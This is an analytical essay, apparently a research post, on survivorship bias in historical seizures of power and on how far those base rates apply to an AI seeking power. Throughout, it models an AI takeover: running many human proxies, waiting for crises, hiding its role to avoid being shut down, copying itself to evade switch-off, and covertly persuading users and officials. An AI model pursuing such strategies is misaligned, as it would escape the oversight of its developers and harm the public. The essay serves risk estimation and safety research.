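Leaving out failures can also make a useless strategy look effective. Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that risky practices can appear to improve performance among surviving companies even if they make no difference on average. Risky companies tend to do either very well or very badly, and those that do badly close or change their approach, so information about their strategies becomes scarce (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

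Suppose, as an invented example of bids for power, that 1,000 movements stake everything on an armed rising and another 1,000 organise patiently. Control of the state scores 100, survival as a small party scores 1, and destruction scores 0. Ten of the risings succeed and the other 990 movements are wiped out, while all the patient movements survive as small parties. Both strategies average 1. But among the movements that still exist, those that staged risings average 100 and the patient ones average 1. The guerrillas who copied Castro were in much the same position, since they took their strategy from the band that had won.

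Denrell and a co-author argued in 2012 that when success breeds further success, the highest performers are not the most skilled on average. Political success often builds on itself in this way. Officers join a coup because they expect others to join, and Hitler's millions of voters made him worth bargaining with. The most spectacular rises may therefore owe more to momentum, and less to the leader's ability, than they seem to.

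The best remedy is to choose cases before knowing how they turned out. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam describes a study he and Hilary Boudet published in 2012 on 20 American communities where companies wanted to build large energy projects that posed significant environmental risks. Federal rules required a formal review of each project, which gave the researchers a list of places with a reason to protest, whether or not anyone did.

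Only one of the twenty communities produced an opposition movement, and it was short-lived and tame. Of the study's 28 protests, 24 took place there. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for the jobs. Someone who had studied only the community with the movement could easily have concluded that environmental threats cause protest movements. With a sample of twenty, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Researchers could study bids for power in a similar way by listing every country that had lost a war or suffered a slump, then counting the movements that tried to take over and the few that succeeded.

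### What winners can show by themselves

Winners are the right cases for testing whether a condition is necessary, meaning that the outcome never happens without it, rather than sufficient, meaning that the outcome always follows it. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, argues that researchers should test a necessary condition on cases where the outcome occurred. If Skocpol's theory is read as a claim about necessary conditions, Geddes's seven defeats without a revolution are irrelevant, and only Mexico and Nicaragua count against it. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development Considerations for Case Selection* likewise recommends that researchers testing necessary conditions often select cases by their outcome.

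Paxton's rule that fascists reached power only where conservatives let them into government is a claim of this kind. Dion's method compares it with a rival hypothesis, such as that half of successful fascists would have had conservative help by coincidence. If both start out equally likely, each winner who had conservative help doubles the odds in favour of Paxton's rule. Mussolini and Hitler bring the odds to four to one, a probability of 80%. Five such winners would bring them to 32 to one, or 97%.

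But the test is weak if nearly everyone has the trait. If the rival hypothesis is that 90% of winners would have had it anyway, Dion finds that it takes almost 30 winners in a row with the trait to reach 95% confidence. A tax system, his example, may well be necessary for a social revolution, but showing this would take a great many cases. Knowing that a condition is necessary also isn't enough to estimate a movement's chance of winning. Romania's Iron Guard, for example, also had conservative help but lost.

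Studying winners can also rule out supposed requirements for taking power. Béla Kun went from prison to running Hungary while the Social Democrats had a far larger following, so a leader does not need the largest following to take office. Collier and Mahoney defend the study of winners partly for this reason and partly because close study of a few cases turns up explanations nobody had thought to look for. For example, a count of parties would not have shown that Papen rescued Hitler because he resented Schleicher.

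However, they warn that close study does not remove the bias in how a researcher chose the cases. Extreme outcomes tend to have unusual combinations of causes, and a researcher who finds such a combination may wrongly expect it to explain ordinary cases too. Papen's resentment helps explain January 1933, but it is little help in predicting what the next extremist party will need to take power.

### The missing number

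Suppose nearly all successful movements had a gifted speaker as their leader. How much should that raise one's estimate for a new movement that has one? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

chance of success with the trait = (b × w) ÷ (b × w + (1 − b) × l)

Here b is the base rate, w is the share of winners who had the trait, and l is the share of losers who had it.

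Of new Dutch parties, 3.2% joined a government. If 90% of the parties that succeeded had a gifted speaker, and 50% of those that failed did too, then out of 1,000 parties, 32 would succeed, about 29 of them with a gifted speaker. Of the 968 that failed, 484 would have one. A party with a gifted speaker would therefore have about 29 chances in 513, or 5.6%, of joining a government, which is higher than 3.2% but still very low.

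The result depends heavily on the share of losers with the trait. The last column of the table uses a base rate of 0.5%, which may be closer to the chance that a group with few resources ever controls a state.

| Losers with the trait | Chance of success if the base rate is 3.2% | Chance of success if the base rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 4.3% |
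| 1% | 75% | 31% |

A list of winners supplies only w. Reading more biographies of winners would make w more precise but would hardly change the answer, which would rise only from 5.6% to 6.2% even if every winner had been a gifted speaker. Researchers also need to know about the losers, and to judge how gifted they were as speakers without being influenced by the result. That is difficult because a speech seems more gifted once the speaker has taken power.

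*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that ruthless ambition works because it is much more common among dictators than in the general population. But the vast majority of people never tried to take over anything, so the difference might only show that ambitious people are more likely to try. The paper doesn't compare dictators with people who tried and failed.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 has this kind of ambition, as do 90% of dictators and 80% of people who tried and failed to become dictators. The trait would be 9,000 times as common among dictators as in the population. Yet among people who try, knowing that someone has it would raise their estimated chance of success only from 3.2% to 3.6%. An AI that is trying to take over has the ambition by assumption, so the relevant comparison is with failed power-seekers.

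Nobody seems to have measured how common such ambition was among the failures, but the cases in earlier sections suggest it was not rare. Guevara published his theory of guerrilla war six years before he went to Bolivia. Huey Long reportedly planned two presidential elections ahead, and Asahara set up 22 ministries for a state that did not exist. Boulanger is the best counterexample, since he refused to seize power when his allies urged him to. Bonaparte, one of the post's own three winners, also seems to have been "more of an opportunist", according to a footnote in the post.

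The post also cites the plans that Lenin and Hitler wrote down in advance. These have a similar weakness as evidence, since people read them closely only because Lenin and Hitler won. Few people go through the papers of an obscure failed leader to see if he had a plan too.

### Whether the conquistadors were cherry-picked

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso because they succeeded. He replied that three conquerors from the same small region, within a few decades, could hardly be a coincidence, especially as dozens of less successful conquerors followed. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but the first two cases led him to expect a third, so he looked for one and found Afonso.

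Kokotajlo also argued that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes", which is hard to accept. Pánfilo de Narváez lost to Cortés in 1520, although he had the larger Spanish force, and then led an expedition to Florida in 1528. Of the roughly 300 men who marched inland, only four returned to Spanish territory. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with some 600 men and spent three years looking for a rich kingdom to conquer. He died near the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico, having conquered nothing. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo's own summary mentions four columns of Spanish reinforcements that an Inca ruler wiped out during a rebellion in Peru.

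Kokotajlo could answer that Narváez and de Soto found no empire to attack in Florida. He notes that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so if only attacks on empires that large count, the Spanish succeeded both times. Choosing cases by the size of the target is legitimate, because the size does not depend on who won. But de Soto hoped to find another Peru, and he had to go to learn that there wasn't one. Anyone estimating his chances before he sailed would have had to count expeditions that found nothing worth conquering.

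The failures also help test explanations of the victories. De Soto had horses, steel weapons and experience from serving under Pizarro in Peru, so the advantages Kokotajlo credits for the victories were evidently not enough. An empire may even have been easier to take than scattered chiefdoms, since an invader could capture its ruler, as both Cortés and Pizarro did. Epidemics may also have helped. After readers stressed the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Comparing the conquests with failed expeditions would probably settle this better than reading more about the winners.

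His argument about coincidence is stronger. If the victories had been flukes, we would have little reason to expect them so close together. But he thinks Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, so the three cases are not independent, and anyone who searches for a third success is likely to find one no matter how many attempts failed. Cherry-picking does not fully explain the pattern, and it does not weaken his main conclusion that such conquests are occasionally possible.

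### Whether winners inflate estimates of AI risk

A list of winners proves that a rise to power is possible. It leads to an overestimate only when someone uses it to judge how often bids succeed.

Someone who puts the chance of an AI gaining power through persuasion at 30%, because Hitler and Lenin did it, should lower that estimate considerably after learning about the movements that failed. But the same two examples are a good reason to raise an estimate of zero that was based on the belief that nobody could rise so far from so little. Other people's estimates may rest on hacking or the speed of AI research, and discounting the list of winners should not change those. It is therefore unclear how much such lists have distorted estimates of AI risk overall.

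Using the success rate of all bids, instead of looking only at winners, can cause the opposite error of underestimating the risk, because most failures were weak attempts. Suppose that 32 of 1,000 bids succeed, but only 100 had competent leaders, money and a plausible plan. If those 100 produced 27 of the successes, a strong bid had a 27% chance and a weak one about 0.6%, so the average of 3.2% would describe neither group. Collier and Mahoney make the general point that adding cases to a comparison can mislead if the added cases have different causes. An AI capable enough to worry about might resemble the strong bids much more than the typical new party.

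Looking only at strong contenders can also hide causes. Collier and Mahoney illustrate this with an invented set of governments, in which performance rises by 0.77 points for each point of civic engagement. When they keep only the high-performing governments, the increase falls to 0.18 points. Comparing Hitler only with Codreanu and Szálasi has a similar effect. All three had large followings and only Hitler won power by his own efforts, so a large following seems to matter little. But two of the five interwar fascist movements with mass support took power, and none of the dozens without it did.

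To correct a base rate for weak attempts, one has to judge strength by what was visible at the start, such as money, members and experience. Otherwise one could dismiss every failure as weak and make the rate as high as one likes. By the measures above, the German communists made a strong attempt in March 1921, and it still collapsed within about two weeks.

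## How far human failure rates carry over to AI

How well human failure rates apply to an AI depends on at what point its bid would otherwise fail and whom it is trying to persuade. Better persuasion might have helped Che Guevara, who could not recruit peasants, and Oswald Mosley, who could not win seats. It would have been of little use to Corneliu Codreanu, who already had a huge following, unless he could have used it on the king.

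### Experiments on willing listeners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark summarised. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. The table shows how much each kind of partner changed their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

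| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| 43 elite debaters, after coaching on how the AI had beaten them | 9.7 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its average reply was 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

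In the fourth experiment, which used real money, Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children separately asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. When the researchers offered people another £1 after four and a half months, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave. An AI would have to keep persuading its followers, though it would have the capacity to do so.

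Signing a petition requires slightly more commitment than changing an opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to people for about seven minutes about real British petitions. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

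However, the versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who already did. The 13-point shift in the other experiments is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI can get people to act. An AI organiser would probably do best where many people already shared a grievance, as human organisers seem to.

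### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used a chatbot as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally.

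These covert arguments shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, though a more sensitive scale picked up a very small effect. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

The difference is partly because openings were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short,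 typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Comparing 1 point with 21 is slightly unfair, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most of the covert remarks were days or weeks old. Recent remarks seemed to work better, but even among users who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

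Users who received the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A determined company or AI could argue more forcefully, but Velez and colleagues point out that this would make the persuasion easier to detect. They also chose an issue on which few people have firm views, so covert persuasion about a presidential candidate might achieve even less.

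This is a more serious problem for an AI that has to hide what it is doing than for one that works through a politician. People expect politicians to be persuasive and to bring up politics, though politicians still have to get people to listen for 14 minutes.

### People who acted for a chatbot

Some people have done much more for a chatbot than sign a petition. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by the software engineer Adele Lopez, is based on her search through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Starting mainly in April 2025, users of OpenAI's GPT-4o model reported that their chatbot had awakened as a conscious being. Many posted its manifestos, set up forums and websites for it, and campaigned for AI rights. They also shared prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots.

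Lopez named the movement Spiralism, after a symbol the chatbots kept returning to. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes a Rolling Stone report that many believers were working together to spread it.

The numbers are small and uncertain. Lopez had confirmed 115 cases, some of them harmless, and guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million users at the time, so even the higher guess would be about one user in 80,000. Brinsa (2026) writes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement. Some of the chatbots wrote plans for a successor to human civilisation, which Lopez considered very silly.

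Lopez went looking for these people, so the cases can't show how often a chatbot that tried to recruit its users would succeed. It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot or the user was leading. Many of the users were already interested in mysticism, and a chatbot that goes along with its user can look as if it has a plan.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was larger, and researchers have measured it better. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within days after users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during those first days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice.

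In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts on X. Of the posts clear enough to classify, about 11% were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning street protests at OpenAI's headquarters before the model's final retirement.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Posts about Spiralism then dropped sharply, according to reporting by The Verge cited in TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*.

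The campaign to save GPT-4o won it a six-month reprieve. Neither Lai nor Wu tested whether GPT-4o had encouraged the campaign, and people often campaign to save discontinued products that cannot talk. The campaign is therefore better evidence that people can become loyal to an AI than that an AI can organise them.

### Where better persuasion would help

No study has measured whether an AI can get people to take part in sustained, costly and coordinated political action. The experiments asked people for part of £1, or for a name and an email address. Spiralism and the campaign for GPT-4o lasted months, but people mostly posted online.

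The available evidence therefore suggests that better persuasion would help most with winning followers, the first stage of a bid for power. It might also help an organisation survive and win seats, since an AI could write to every member every day. Sharing in government and controlling the state depend much more on a few politicians, officials and officers.

The Dutch parties give a rough idea of how much a large early advantage would help. About 16% of newcomers won a seat, and 20% of those joined a government, or about 3.2% of all newcomers. Suppose an AI tripled a party's chance of winning a seat, which is roughly the AI's advantage over the canvassers in raising donations. The party's chance of joining a government would then be 48% × 20%, or about 9.6%. Even if the party were certain to win a seat, that chance would only be 20%.

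This probably underestimates the benefit, because a very persuasive party would win more seats and be harder to leave out. However, rulers still shut out Codreanu and Szálasi.

### Building a movement

There are good reasons to think an AI could do better than human founders. Coughlin could not answer each of his listeners, whereas an AI could hold millions of conversations at once. It would not get tired, or panic and flee to Brussels as Boulanger did, and it could wait decades for a war or an economic slump. But tailoring its arguments to each listener might help less than people expect, since Velez and colleagues note that earlier research found only modest effects.

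Many people also trust chatbots already. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. A founder who already has that sort of relationship with people is in a much better position to recruit them than a stranger is. In the covert experiment, users who had trusted the chatbot beforehand did seem to be persuaded more, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

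An AI, however, has no standing as a person. Before most of these experiments, sceptics of takeover scenarios argued that Napoleon and Hitler inspired loyalty through their presence, their speeches and what they had done, and that a voice on a screen may not be able to. The devotion to GPT-4o weakens this objection only a little, because so few people were involved. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that their results come from text conversations between strangers, and that human persuaders might do better face to face or with an audience that already knows them.

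An AI could use a human front man, but then the followers would be loyal to that person. French royalists could not stop Boulanger from running away, and Franz von Papen was wrong to think he could control Hitler. An AI might choose its front man more carefully and know more about him than Papen knew about Hitler, but it would still have no obvious way to replace him once he had a mass following.

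Rival parties would have AI too, but the experiments compared AI with humans, so they can't show how much of AI's advantage would remain if both sides used it. A new party might gain the most, because it could afford a campaign that only large parties can run now. But if every party's persuasion improves equally, voters may just receive more messages and ignore them.

Finally, the developer can switch an AI off, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This would be harder if the AI had copied itself to other computers or if a government depended on it. The arrest of a human leader is similar, and some movements have survived it.

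The human success rate is therefore a reasonable starting point for an AI that tries to build a mass movement. The AI's rate would probably be higher, perhaps several times higher for an AI much more capable than today's, because the early stages would be easier. But it would still face most of the obstacles that stopped Codreanu.

### Advising people in office

An AI advising people who already hold power would not need followers or seats in parliament, so the failed movements are much weaker evidence about its chances. In January 1933, an AI advising several of the men around President Hindenburg would have had more influence than most parties.

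AI systems are already getting this kind of access. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* notes that in January 2026 the US defence secretary announced plans to put Elon Musk's Grok chatbot on the Pentagon's network, alongside Google's AI. One reader of the post added a case from Britain, where police barred an Israeli football team's fans from a match partly because of a previous visit that an AI had made up. Nobody had tried to deceive the police, but they hadn't checked whether the visit took place.

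The post argues that officials will have strong reasons not to check their AI's advice. Those who question everything it tells them will work more slowly than rivals who trust theirs. The AI will also summarise much of what they read, so evidence against its advice may never reach them. A competing AI could expose a lie, but only if it could see the lie and its goals favoured exposing it. An official who hears two AIs disagree might just pick the one he likes better.

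A commenter on the post objected that this is about officials deferring to a very competent adviser and has little to do with persuasion. That seems right, and it also limits what we can learn from the experiments. The covert experiment is the closest to this situation, and its tiny effect is mildly reassuring. But an official who asks an AI about policy all day gives it far more chances to influence them than someone planning a holiday does, and has more reason to act on its answers.

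A better comparison would be with human advisers who tried to rule through a king or a president. Nobody seems to have counted how many tried or how many succeeded. Papen, for example, talked Hindenburg into appointing Hitler, but within months he had lost nearly all influence over the government he had arranged.

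## Whether many cheap attempts overcome a low success rate

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI could overcome a low success rate by backing multiple human proxies and putting more effort behind those who made progress. An AI needs few resources to talk to people, so it might be able to keep trying after many failures.

The writer's friend doubted such plans because he thought the market for power was efficient, with so many people competing that no easy route stays unused for long. A society that pushes back may also not fall for the same trick twice. The writer replied that political geniuses have beaten this market in troubled times. Who is right depends largely on how one attempt affects the others.

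### Independent attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each proxy's chance of success, p, is 3%, roughly the share of new Dutch parties that joined a government, 100 proxies give the AI a 95% chance of at least one success. Joining a coalition is much easier than controlling a state, so 3% is probably too high. If p is 0.5%, 100 proxies give a 39% chance, and the AI would need about 600 to reach 95%. Using that many might not be hard for a system that can hold millions of conversations at once. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't refute the proposal, as long as the attempts are independent.

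### Attempts that fail together

The attempts probably would not be independent, because bids for power tend to need the same conditions, such as a lost war or an economic collapse. Suppose that such conditions hold 10% of the time, when each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and that every attempt fails the rest of the time. Each attempt still succeeds 3% of the time on average. But if the AI launches 100 attempts at once, its chance of at least one success is only 0.1 × (1 − 0.7^100), or about 10%, which is almost the same as its chance with ten attempts.

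Now suppose that conditions change at random from one period to the next, and that the AI can keep trying for 20 periods.

| Plan | Total attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts in one period | 100 | 10% |
| One attempt in each of 20 periods | 20 | 46% |
| Five attempts in each of 20 periods | 100 | 82% |
| 100 attempts in each of 20 periods | 2,000 | 88% |

Twenty attempts spread over time do far better than 100 at once, so patience can matter more than the number of attempts. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on this patience. It also expects AI to cause crises itself, for example through mass unemployment, which would make open conditions more common.

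Spreading proxies over many countries would help too, since countries don't all have crises at the same time, although the First World War and the Depression each affected dozens at once. The proxies would also share an adviser, so if the AI misjudged how generals respond to a coup, it could give the same bad advice to all 100 proxies, much as the Latin American guerrillas of the 1960s all relied on one mistaken reading of Cuba.

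### Failures that end the programme

A failed attempt might also reveal the AI's involvement. Suppose the AI makes one attempt after another, and each failure has a probability d of ending the whole programme, perhaps because the developer finds out and shuts the system down. The AI succeeds at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails but gets away with it, and is back where it started. Its chance S of ever succeeding therefore satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives:

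S = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the programme (d) | Chance of ever succeeding, if p is 3% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
| 3% | 51% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

These figures already allow for an unlimited number of attempts. The AI has an even chance only if d is about as low as p. Starting from a d of 10%, halving d by hiding better would raise the AI's chance from 24% to 38%, about the same as the 39% it would reach by doubling p instead.

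Running the attempts at the same time makes it harder for the AI to stay hidden. If each of 100 proxies has a 1% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Exposure may not stop the AI, though, because people have to believe the accusation. The congressman who rightly accused the Rajneesh commune faced disbelief.

An AI that could recognise favourable conditions would do much better. If it acted only when p was 30%, with d at 10%, its chance of ever succeeding would be 81%. But the German communists showed how hard it is to tell when the right moment has come, and it is unclear how much better an AI would be at this.

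### Several proxies for one office

If 100 proxies compete for control of the same country at the same time, at most one can win, so their average chance of success cannot be more than 1%. They would also compete for followers and money. The 95% figure is based on an average of three winners, so it could only apply to proxies in different countries or at different times. An AI that spread its proxies around the world would also have little control over which country it got, and some countries would be far more useful than others.

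Putting more support behind the leading proxies would reduce this competition, but early progress is an unreliable guide to which proxies will succeed. A sponsor choosing among its proxies in June 1919 would have backed Béla Kun, who lost power within weeks. In 1928 it might have dropped the Nazis. Favoring movements with more followers should still help somewhat, since none of the small fascist movements of the period took power by its own efforts.

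Other people would have AI advisers too. One reader of the post expected that if AI made everyone more persuasive, many more people would compete for power and power would be spread more evenly. This would lower each proxy's chance of success. But another reader thought that whoever owned the most powerful AI systems might end up with nearly all the power.

### Who learns faster

So far p has stayed the same from one attempt to the next. With p at 3%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 46%. If the AI learns from its failures, so that each one raises the next attempt's chance by a tenth (from 3% to 3.3%, and so on), the overall chance rises to 84%. If its opponents learn faster and each failure lowers the next attempt's chance by a tenth, the overall chance falls to 23%, and even with unlimited attempts it would never rise above about 26%.

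The figure of a tenth is invented, but the calculation shows that extra attempts soon stop helping if opponents learn fast enough. This is why the friend's argument about a reactive society is serious.

### The Communist International's portfolio

The closest historical equivalent to an AI with many proxies is probably the Communist International, or Comintern. *The Comintern* (McDermott and Agnew, 1996) describes the organization's mission as building a "world party" dedicated to the armed overthrow of capitalism. The organization supported communist parties in dozens of countries from 1919 until Stalin dissolved it in 1943. It offered them far more than persuasion. In 1922, for example, it was sending Estonia's illegal communist party 300,000 to 400,000 marks a month, at least six times what the commander of the Estonian armed forces later earned.

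The table covers armed risings between the world wars, outside Germany and Hungary, that Soviet or Comintern officials planned or actively supported.

| Rising | Result | Did the Soviet army fight for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, May 1920 | Failed within two days | No, though it conquered Georgia in 1921 |
| Mongolia, 1921 | Took power | Yes |
| Bulgaria, September 1923 | Failed after two weeks | No |
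| Tatarbunary, Romania, September 1924 | Failed within four days | No, though armed groups crossed from Soviet territory |
| Estonia, December 1924 | Failed in a morning | No |
| Shanghai, 1926–27 | Helped Chiang Kai-shek to power; he then massacred communists | No |
| Nanchang and Hunan, China, August–September 1927 | Failed; survivors retreated to the countryside | No |
| Canton, China, December 1927 | Failed within three days | No |
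| Brazil, November 1935 | Failed in four days | No |

Only one of the nine risings took power, and it had the Soviet army's help. The count depends on some judgements, such as treating three risings in Shanghai as one case. It also leaves out risings in the Dutch East Indies in 1926–27 and El Salvador in 1932 because Moscow's part in them is doubtful, but these failed too. McDermott and Agnew likewise call Mongolia the sole exception to the Comintern's failure in its lifetime.

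Even an attempt backed by the Soviet army could fail. In November 1918, a few months before the Comintern was founded, Soviet Russia invaded Estonia and set up a puppet government in the border town of Narva. The Estonian army, with British naval support, drove the invaders out by the following spring.

Eight failures are weak evidence of the exact success rate. If each rising had an independent 3% chance of success, all eight would still fail 78% of the time. Eight straight failures would be surprising only if the rate were above about 30%. The record is better evidence of how the attempts affected one another.

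### One sponsor's mistakes

The Comintern's attempts were far from independent. *The Soviet Precedent and the Wave of Isomorphic Emulation Efforts* (2021), a chapter by the political scientist Kurt Weyland, argues that Lenin's success set off a wave of hasty, badly planned imitations, which "uniformly failed". Moscow also set the parties' strategy and changed it for all of them at once. According to a chronology by Hallas, the Comintern's executive declared in March 1925 that "The period of revolutionary upsurge has ended".

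The rising in Estonia had failed three months earlier. A communist-controlled organisation had won about a tenth of the seats in parliament in 1923, and the economy was in trouble. In August 1924 the Estonian communists asked Moscow for weapons, predicting that the right moment would come within two or three months and not return for years. In *The Communist coup attempt in Estonia on 1 December 1924*, Hiio uses party archives to show that senior Soviet politicians, army officers and intelligence officials supervised the preparations. By November these officials had doubts and warned the Estonians not to start before they were ready. An order to stop came on 29 November, too late to prevent the rising.

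The attack on Tallinn, the capital, began at 5.30 a.m. on 1 December. The plan called for 400 men in the assault squads, but only 227 turned up. They captured the main railway station, the central post office and an air force base, but failed to take the army's weapons. They had hoped some soldiers would change sides, but very few did. Workers did not rise to support them, and the government had beaten them by mid-morning.

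Erich Wollenberg, who contributed to the Comintern's manual on insurrection, Neuberg's *Armed Insurrection* (1928), blamed the Comintern's head, Grigory Zinoviev. In a much later preface to the English edition, he wrote that Zinoviev had arranged the rising behind the party's back, wanting a victory that would strengthen him against Stalin and set off revolutions in other countries. Hiio's archival evidence makes the secrecy hard to believe, since so many senior people knew. But Zinoviev may well have had those motives, and a sponsor with private reasons to want a rising is likely to overrate its chances. An AI could similarly overrate its chances if it had to act before its developer replaced it.

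After the failure, Estonian courts martial had 97 people executed in Tallinn alone, and the party did not rebuild its underground organisation until 1928. The sponsor, however, went unpunished. Estonia kept normal diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union throughout, even though Estonian officials knew of Soviet support for the communists. The Comintern could keep trying because a great power backed it. An AI without a state to protect it would have a much higher d, unless governments or companies depended on it so heavily that they were afraid to switch it off.

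### Lessons on both sides

The Comintern studied its defeats. Its manual, *Armed Insurrection*, which a group of Soviet and foreign communists wrote under the invented name A. Neuberg, examined the risings in Tallinn, Hamburg, Canton and Shanghai. But Crawford (1971), in a review with the same title, complains that the manual blamed every failure on local leaders and never on Moscow. Wollenberg, who contributed to the account of Hamburg, admitted that it was distorted to discredit a party leader who had fallen from favour. Zinoviev, the head of the Comintern, was the main speaker at a secret conference that survivors of the Estonian rising held to work out what had gone wrong.

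An AI might assess its failed bids more honestly because it has no party career to protect. But it would still struggle to learn why a bid failed, since each one takes years and fails for several reasons at once.

Governments also learned from past risings. In *Some Experiences of the Armed Class Struggle*, an article in the Comintern's press, Alfred (1929) complained that communist parties did little to study the past decade's risings while their opponents were busy studying them. Alfred described the French general staff's "Plan Z" for responding to a rising in Paris, in which troops would leave the city so that the crowds could not win them over, gather at Versailles with reinforcements and retake Paris from outside. After the Tallinn rising, Estonia revived its volunteer Defence League and reorganised its security police. The heads of the Estonian, Latvian and Finnish security services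 met the following year to compare what they knew.

Some governments used far more violence than they needed to, which Weyland (2021), in *The Suppression of Isomorphic Emulation Efforts and Its Limited Regime Effects*, attributes to an exaggerated fear of communism. Wolfe's *Communist Revolts of 1935* describes how the four-day rising in Brazil led to a decade of repression, which also fell on unions and left-wing groups that had taken no part. One failed proxy can therefore ruin the chances of others who have never heard of him. Overreaction is also harmful in itself, since the Brazilian president, Getúlio Vargas, used the rising to justify measures that led to a dictatorship.

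### Winners who stop obeying

China is the strongest example of a movement succeeding through persistence. On Comintern instructions, the Chinese communists had joined the Kuomintang, Chiang Kai-shek's nationalist party, so Moscow was in effect backing two rivals for control of China. In April 1927 the Kuomintang, the stronger of the two, massacred communists in Shanghai. The communists then shifted from strikes in the cities to guerrilla war in the countryside. This shift was under way when Strakhov (1928) reported to the Comintern's congress in *The Lessons of the Chinese Revolution*. The communists took power in 1949, after 22 years of civil war and a Japanese invasion that had badly weakened Chiang.

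Communists in Yugoslavia and Albania also took power at the end of the Second World War, largely with their own armies. The Comintern's parties won almost nothing for two decades, then several won within a few years when a huge war made it possible. This fits the model in which conditions change over time, and it supports the post's argument that an AI could wait.

But the Comintern no longer existed by then, and the parties that had won by themselves had less need of Moscow. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948, and China broke with Stalin's successors about a decade later. The governments that Soviet troops had installed in eastern Europe mostly stayed obedient. An AI would face the same difficulty, because a proxy who controls an army and a police force no longer has to listen to his adviser. The chance that some proxy wins is therefore higher, possibly much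 higher, than the chance that the AI ends up in control.

### The unknown quantities for AI

Nobody has measured any of these formulas' inputs for an AI. It is easier to say which way each would move the answer.

| Unknown | Would raise the AI's chance | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Each proxy's chance of success | AI advice helps with generals and coalition partners | It helps only with winning followers |
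| How often conditions are open | AI causes unemployment and political crises | Governments handle the disruption well |
| How closely attempts are linked | Proxies use different methods in different countries | The AI repeats one mistake everywhere |
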